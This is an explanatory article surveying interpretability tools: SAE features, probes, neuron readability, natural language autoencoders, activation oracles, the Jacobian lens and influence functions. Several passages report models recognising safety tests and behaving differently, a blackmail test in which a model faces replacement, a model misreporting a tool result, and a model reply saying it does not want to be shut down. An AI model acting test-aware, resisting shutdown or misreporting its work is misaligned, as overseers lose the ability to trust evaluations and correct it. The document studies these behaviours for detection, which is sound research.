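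A developer could learn from this that the model has a direction for a certain pattern of name, which few people would have thought to look for. If a chatbot kept confusing two people called James, the developer could check whether this feature is active for both and whether any other feature separates them. If the label is right, the feature should be active on "James Brown" and inactive on "Jane Brown", though it's unclear what should happen on "St James's Park". The label is still a hypothesis, so the developer would need to test such cases before relying on it.

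Feature labels are often only approximately correct. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared SAE features with a concept that has an exact definition, the first letter of a token. In 55% of cases, the feature covered almost all the tokens that begin with the letter, but it also covered many others, making its full set 2.7 times as large as the letter's. No feature matched a letter exactly. Testing a label on a few new examples can easily miss such errors, so the paper recommends scoring labels on the whole vocabulary.

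Developers can test whether a feature affects a model's output by steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations. A label alone can't show this. Anthropic found a feature for unsafe code in its Claude Sonnet model. Time's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reports that the model wrote code with a bug that an attacker could exploit when researchers strengthened the feature, and harmless code when they suppressed it. This is evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, rather than only being active when code is unsafe.

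Early results like this one raised hopes that SAEs would make language models readable in general. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointment that followed in 2024 and 2025. A feature that seemed to stand for God might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Different SAEs trained on the same model also produced different features, and SAEs generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

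### Probes

A probe is one of those simpler methods. The developer chooses a property, collects inputs with and without it, and records the network's activations at some layer. A classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *x* + *v*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the input has the property. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the direction *w* and the offset *v* so that *p* is close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for the rest.

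Astral Codex Ten gives an example with three neurons whose average activation on texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). The crudest probe uses this average as its direction. A new activation of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) then scores 0.825, while (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15. With *w* set to ten times the average and *v* to −5, the probabilities that the texts are about cats are 96% and 3%. A trained probe also scores activations along a direction, but it learns that direction from texts that are not about cats as well as texts that are, so it can ignore neurons that are active on everything.

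Developers use a probe to answer a question they already have. Anthropic, for example, wanted to know whether its Claude Mythos Preview model behaved well in tests for cheating only because it recognised them as tests. The company trained a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, and ran it during the tests. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe detected this awareness in 8% to 17% of cases. Developers can't take good behaviour in those cases as evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

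A probe suits a developer who already suspects something specific, such as evaluation awareness. An SAE might have no clear feature for it, and the developer would have to search a huge dictionary to find out. An SAE is better suited to a developer who does not yet know what is wrong, because it can turn up features that nobody would have trained a probe to find, such as the one for people called James.

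The training examples limit what a probe can detect. If all the cat texts were about pets, the probe might miss cats in a biology textbook. A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the property. For example, prompts from real users and prompts from test suites differ in length and style, and a probe for evaluation awareness could detect those differences instead. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it.

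### The claim that neurons are already readable

SAEs became popular because researchers thought that single neurons were unreadable. On October 15, 2026, Cammarata, who had since moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and these two sides, or poles, can stand for different things. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He also returned to GPT-2 XL and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

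Cammarata first re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. The pictures that activate it share a V shape, found in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. "V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts responses to things that are neither. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

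Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings that build on its original one as training goes on. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired on "pr", on some unreadable strings in web addresses and on some Bengali text. The strings turned out to be encoded words containing "pr". On this account, a neuron's meanings are related within the network, whereas superposition puts unrelated meanings in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

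Reactions ranged from calling the work a major moment in scientific history to indifference. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said it was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

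Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, then reveals that all of them come from Italy. Such a neuron might detect Italian things, but a clever reader can find a theme in almost any list. To settle the question, researchers would have to predict the neuron's response to new Italian and non-Italian things. Goodfire says its automatic explanations do predict when neurons fire, but how well they must do so to count is disputed.

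The headline rise from 1.7% to 90% is also misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the two figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models and different standards. The result for GPT-2 XL keeps the model the same, but the standard still changes from a numerical score to a judgement about the neuron's main meaning.

Nanda also worries that someone who knows a neuron's main role may not know everything it does, and better labels would not remove this worry. A neuron for pointed objects could have a different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Knowing the main role may be enough for a developer who wants to know why a chatbot produced a particular sentence, but ruling out a rare and dangerous behaviour would also require understanding the combinations and the weak activations.

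Goodfire's follow-up post, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the weak activations in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that such results depend on the texts used. Interpretation is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. An average loss could hardly show whether the removed activations mattered in a few unusual texts.

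Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when judged across their whole range. Their weaker activations fell into several distinct groups. These results fit Cammarata's claim about neurons' main jobs and support Nanda's doubts about completeness.

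None of this refutes superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a hypothesis that hasn't been established for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. SAEs can find readable features even without superposition, so their success isn't strong evidence for it.

### What changes for developers who relied on SAEs

Developers can now reasonably start with the neurons. Neurons need no extra training, whereas an SAE for a large model needs a huge number of recorded activations. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire collected 3 billion activations in one night for its work on the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the network.

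In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons are good enough to explain a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are" rather than "is". They then looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserved the model's preference for the right verb when they fixed every neuron outside the set at its average activation. About 200 neurons preserved it almost perfectly, which made the explanation as compact as one built from SAE features.

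Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse partly because they used the layer's output, where the weights have already mixed the neurons' activations. Using the activations before that mixing made the explanations about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues eliminated the remaining difference by replacing integrated gradients with a different attribution method. But the task, subject-verb agreement, is simple, and its answer is known in advance.

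Existing results from learned features may still hold. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, both in the directions that switch the feature on and in the directions it adds to the output. In the later layers of four Gemma models, such features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary but 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different random seed, while the other features varied more. A developer who has based a decision on a transcoder feature could check whether it matches a neuron, and be more cautious if it does not.

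Learned features are still better than neurons at detecting narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated the feature most. For neurons, the figure was close to zero in ordinary models and 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model. A developer who suspects that a particular phrase triggers a fault would therefore do better to use a transcoder, an SAE or a probe for that phrase than to examine individual neurons.

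SAEs also remain useful in parts of a language model that have no neurons of this kind. One is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. No function acts on its numbers one at a time, so there is little reason to expect its features to line up with single numbers. The James feature comes from the residual stream. Neuronpedia lists new SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that developers will use different tools for the neurons, the residual stream and the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

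## Can a model's internal state be put into words?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in words, so it doesn't require labels, as neurons and SAE features do, or a question chosen in advance, as a probe does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Anthropic used it in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

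### From activation to text and back

The developer first picks one layer of the model, for example about two-thirds of the way through. At that layer the model computes one activation for every token it reads or writes. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the developer trains the NLA by scoring each description on how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it.

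The verbaliser, the network that writes the description, is a copy of the model under study with a fixed prompt to describe an activation. A language model normally converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before the first layer. At one position in the verbaliser's prompt, the activation replaces those numbers. The verbaliser then writes four or five snippets of text.

The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description but never sees the original text. A final linear step converts its own activation at the last token into *ĥ*, an estimate of the original activation *h*. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error:

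*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

All activations are first scaled to length 1. If *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and *ĥ* is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To judge whether that is good, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.4, and the NLA's average error is 0.08. The NLA then explains 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8 of the variance. This fraction is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the mean.

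### The warm start and reinforcement learning

Training fails if it begins with plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a summarisation task. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, NLAs typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance.

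So far, the verbaliser has only learned to imitate guesses by a model that saw the text but not the activation. In the next stage, both networks train on the reconstruction error. Ordinary gradient descent works for the reconstructor, because a small change in its weights makes a small change in *ĥ*, but not for the verbaliser, which affects the error only through its choice of words. A small change in the verbaliser's weights might make "Russian" slightly more likely than "French", but there is no word halfway between the two, so a gradient cannot pass back through the text.

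Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished description. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, each gets a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. By the end of this stage, the NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments without the warm start, the verbaliser's output became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

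There is also some evidence that the verbaliser reads the activation itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with activations made by adding and subtracting other activations, in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

### Why Claude answered English prompts in Russian

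Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied to English messages not just in Russian but also in Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Korean. In the vodka message, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", which is consistent with the result of changing that word to "champagne".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then analysed five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. In every transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently in the descriptions well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The verbaliser was therefore not mentioning foreign languages at random.

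The researchers asked what kind of training could have taught the model to look for a user's supposed first language. Suppose someone translated the user's side of a Russian conversation into English but left the reply in Russian. A model trained on such examples could lower its loss by picking up faint traces of Russian in the English prompt. The researchers suspected that the supervised fine-tuning data contained examples like this before they found them.

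The faulty examples strongly support the explanation because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. Retraining without them would test more strictly whether they caused the switching. A developer could also have found the fault by searching the data for prompts with replies in a different language, but would have needed a reason to run that search.

### Editing a description to change the output

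Developers can also use NLAs to steer a model. They edit a description, pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions at the end of that line indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and steered with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

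In another experiment, the user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of a single token. Steering the model with the difference between the two descriptions produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice.

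Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker interpretation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The steering direction contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The experiment shows that something in the activation affects the choice, but this could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. The original behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

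### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

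Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this unstated evaluation awareness in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description at each one. A language model then checked whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Its judgements agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

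A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in only one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would still count as aware. The researchers therefore used controls from real deployment: internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ordinary user conversations, and conversations flagged as harmful, which look more like safety tests. Only 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts counted as aware, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

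Awareness of being tested, as measured by NLAs, was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers used three manipulations that should raise or lower this awareness and checked whether the NLA measure changed accordingly. One of the three was the comparison between evaluations and deployment.

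The researchers steered the model using a direction computed from the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. In all six evaluations, adding this direction raised NLA-measured awareness and subtracting it lowered that awareness.

Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

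Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and deployment, but they argue that it may not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would track the same difference. The steering experiment partly addresses this objection, because its two prompts differed in whether they mentioned testing. But adding a direction for testing may simply put that concept into the activations for the verbaliser to read, so the experiment doesn't establish what the unsteered model represented.

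The distinction may not matter much to a developer trying to make a test more realistic, since artificial formatting is also worth removing, but it matters more for a claim about why the model behaved well. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary and a rate of 20% does not mean that the model was 20% confident it was being tested. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

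### Confabulation

Researchers call the invented claims in NLA descriptions confabulations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text about Jonn Hart, a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

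A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is usually more reliable about the general theme of a text than about its details. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of the claims Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA made about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about specific details. Even the false claims tend to be related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real collection of such records that the passage never mentioned.

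Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. One likely reason is that neighbouring activations share much of their content, while the verbaliser invents different details each time. Anthropic's researchers therefore give more weight to recurring claims, as they did when investigating why Claude had misreported a tool's result. But they tested this approach only on claims about the text, which anyone can check. A verbaliser with a consistent bias could repeat the same false claim about the model's reasoning at every token.

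Better reconstruction does not necessarily make the descriptions more truthful. Anthropic's NLAs confabulated at a roughly constant rate throughout training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions' claims were supported by the text. Some of the rest may be true, since claims about what comes next cannot be confirmed from the text. The descriptions were still informative, because another language model could use them to pick a text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

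Zhang and Turner tested how accurate an NLA's explanations must be for it to reconstruct well. They had Claude write false summaries and used them for the warm start of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Only 0.7% of this NLA's claims were plausible, yet it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained normally. In the normal NLA, 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% right after the warm start. Claude's false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. An NLA trained only on the part of the summaries about the last word reached 0.67.

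*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions fits an activation better. The original description fit better than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It fit better than a copy with one false claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing in a sample of 35 conversations. The test used the real activation, which a human reader cannot interpret, so a person with only the description would probably do no better at spotting the false claim.

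Claims about the purpose of an activation are harder still to check. Šekrst and Geld imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those two words. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse. A developer who wants to rely on such a claim has to test it separately.

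Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which changes what training rewards. The reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and learns to remove the noise. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and the description is only "horizontal". Without the noisy copy, this description would not improve the reconstructor's best single guess, because left and right average to zero. But if the noisy copy points up and to the right, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right, so the description is rewarded. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73% on the three open models, with similar usefulness overall.

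### Asking questions with activation oracles

A developer with a specific question about an activation can use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer such questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start the oracle's prompt with placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They then add the activations from the model under study to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.

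The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others are questions about the instructions in a system prompt. In the rest, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from. This training takes much less compute than training an NLA. An oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours, while the reinforcement learning for an NLA on the smaller Gemma-3-27B took 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs).

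In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had never been trained on activations from these models, and the word did not appear in the text.

An oracle can also answer from the question alone, or from general knowledge. Suppose a developer asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, and the oracle says yes in 90% of cases where the model does and 45% of cases where it doesn't. A yes then doubles the odds that the model represents the user as Russian. Suppose also that an NLA mentions Russian in 60% of the cases where the model represents it and 1% of the others. A mention then multiplies the odds by 60. An unprompted statement is therefore stronger evidence, as long as the NLA rarely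 makes it by chance. Other foreign languages were nearly absent from the five language-switching transcripts, which suggests that chance mentions were rare there.

A topic's absence from an NLA's description is much weaker evidence, because the description has room for only a few topics. A developer with a specific suspicion may still prefer to ask an oracle, and to test it on control cases where the answer should be no. The wording of the question also needs checking, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. They also found that when the oracles confidently made things up, it was harder to recognise than when an NLA did. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case a correct answer gives the developer no information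 beyond what was already in the transcript.

NLAs and oracles may also describe what is present without explaining what caused the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them reduced the number of responses with this error from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

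NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs all failed to improve the agent's predictions, although such tools had helped agents find faults that researchers planted by fine-tuning. The NLA descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A developer with access to the model can test an edit directly, so descriptions may be most useful for suggesting which edits to try.

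### A cheaper readout: the Jacobian lens

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives a ranked list of words instead of a description. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

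For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation *h*_ℓ would change the activation at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They average this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

The result is one matrix, *J*_ℓ, for each layer ℓ. Averaging across texts matters because a single text would mix the activation's general tendency with its use in that context. To read an activation, the developer multiplies it by *J*_ℓ and applies the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

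When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model sometimes revealed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. This is evidence that such representations can affect how a model behaves in a test, which the NLA measurements alone do not establish. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in one of the commentaries on the work (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

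The basic lens shows only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A developer who saw "Russian" and "user" in its list would also have to guess how the two are related, whereas an NLA can write a sentence about it. But the lens needs very little computation. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the lens's computing requirements, found that monitoring a model with it adds almost no overhead while the model generates text, if the lens checks only a small set of words.

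Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some token positions add a lot of noise to the average, so the J++ lens groups similar activations and computes a separate matrix for each group. It then combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The result is still one matrix per layer, so developers can use it in place of the original lens without changing the rest of their tools.

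## Which training examples caused a behaviour?

To correct the training data, a developer needs to know which examples taught the network to behave as it does. Training-data attribution estimates how the network would have behaved if it had been trained without a particular example. For instance, a spam filter might let a fraudulent email through because somebody labelled a few similar training emails as harmless.

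The direct way to test whether a training example caused a behaviour is to remove it, train again and compare the two networks. Testing 100,000 examples this way takes 100,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics to estimate each example's effect without retraining the network.

### The influence function

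Koh and Liang imagine giving a training example *z* slightly more weight in the training loss. The influence function estimates how fast the loss on a test example *t* would then change:

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example *z* with respect to the network's weights. Training on *z* moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient ∇*L*(*t*) measures how the loss on the test example *t* changes as the weights move. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the effect of *z* in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

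Removing one of *n* examples changes its weight by −1/*n*, so the predicted change in the test loss is −*I*(*z*, *t*)/*n*.

A model with a single weight *θ* is small enough to check by hand. It predicts *y* as *θx*, with loss ½(*y* − *θx*)², and has four training examples (*x*, *y*):

(2, 4), (2, 4), (1, 2), (1, 7)

The first three examples fit *θ* = 2 exactly. In the last one, somebody typed *y* = 7 instead of 2. The best weight for all four is Σ*xy*/Σ*x*² = 25/10 = 2.5. The second derivative of each loss is *x*², so *H* is the average, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5.

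The gradient of each loss is −*x*(*y* − *θx*), which is −4.5 for the mistyped example and 1.5 for a test example (1, 1). The influence is therefore −1.5 × (1/2.5) × (−4.5) = 2.7, and removing the mistyped example should change the test loss by −2.7/4 = −0.675. Retraining on the other three examples gives *θ* = 2 and lowers the test loss from 1.125 to 0.5, a change of −0.625, which is close to the estimate.

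The formula is less accurate for one of the (2, 4) examples. It predicts that removing the example would raise the test loss by 0.3, but the true increase is 0.56. The formula is only accurate for small changes, and removing this example is a large one because it supplies 4 of the 10 units in Σ*x*².

### Why the inverse Hessian is costly

In the example above, inverting *H* means dividing by 2.5. With *p* weights, *H* has *p*² entries, and the number of steps needed to invert it grows with *p*³. For a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries and about 10²⁷ steps.

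Koh and Liang approximate *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*t*) without building the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying *H* by vectors. Each product takes about as long as computing a gradient. They do this approximation once for each test example, then multiply the result by the gradient of every training example. This is still too slow for a large language model, because the approximation may take thousands of products.

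*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations that need less computation. Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together. K-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have a million entries each.

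The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models usually stop earlier. Removing one of many documents that teach the same thing may change nothing, as with repeated facts in a long prompt.

### Early uses in finding bad data

Koh and Liang tested the method on spam classification with 4,147 training emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person who checks some of the emails and corrects any wrong labels. To choose which emails to check first, they ranked them by each email's influence on its own loss, which is large when the model would get that email badly wrong without having trained on it. In the small regression above, this score has a size of 8.1 for the mistyped example and at most 1.6 for the others. Checking emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking the highest-loss emails first or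 checking at random.

They also built a faulty model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Its training data had only four children, three of whom had returned, and it wrongly classified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 input variables had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

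Both models were simple logistic regressions. Koh and Liang also tested a neural network with only 2,616 weights that had not finished training. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

### Influence functions in large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, they searched for the training text behind an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little connection to its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks the crew to stay, and a story about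 a man trying to survive in a desert.

This suggests that larger models generalise from more abstract similarities, but it gives developers little guidance on what to delete, because influence was spread over many passages and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data. They also did not test whether removing the passages would change the reply. Earlier work had found that influence functions are poor estimates of the effect of retraining a neural network, so Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a different quantity, which describes smaller changes around the trained weights.

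Later tests were often discouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models? (2024)* found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier studies in which influence methods were worse at finding the source of a fact than BM25, a standard text search that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that two influence methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, recovered a smaller share of the right documents when many documents stated the same fact. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When only one document stated each fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK recovered less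 than 10% and EK-FAC recovered 45%. Text search did well in both cases, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

A document's score averages over all its tokens, though only a few of them may state the fact. The usual loss, −log *p*, makes this worse. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

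gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model has learned a fact well and predicts the key token with *p* = 0.99, the usual gradient is 1% as large as the gradient of the negative log-odds. The tokens the model learned the fact from therefore contribute almost nothing to the score. Switching to the negative log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

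Yu and colleagues then deleted the top-ranked documents from a different dataset and retrained. The model's accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46%. These drops are much stronger evidence that the documents caused the behaviour than a plausible list would be, although they still concern short factual answers.

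Training examples can influence a behaviour without resembling it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and confirmed that a model needed those sentences to learn it. The examples that influence functions identified were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. A developer looking at these examples may therefore struggle to tell an indirect cause from an error in the method.

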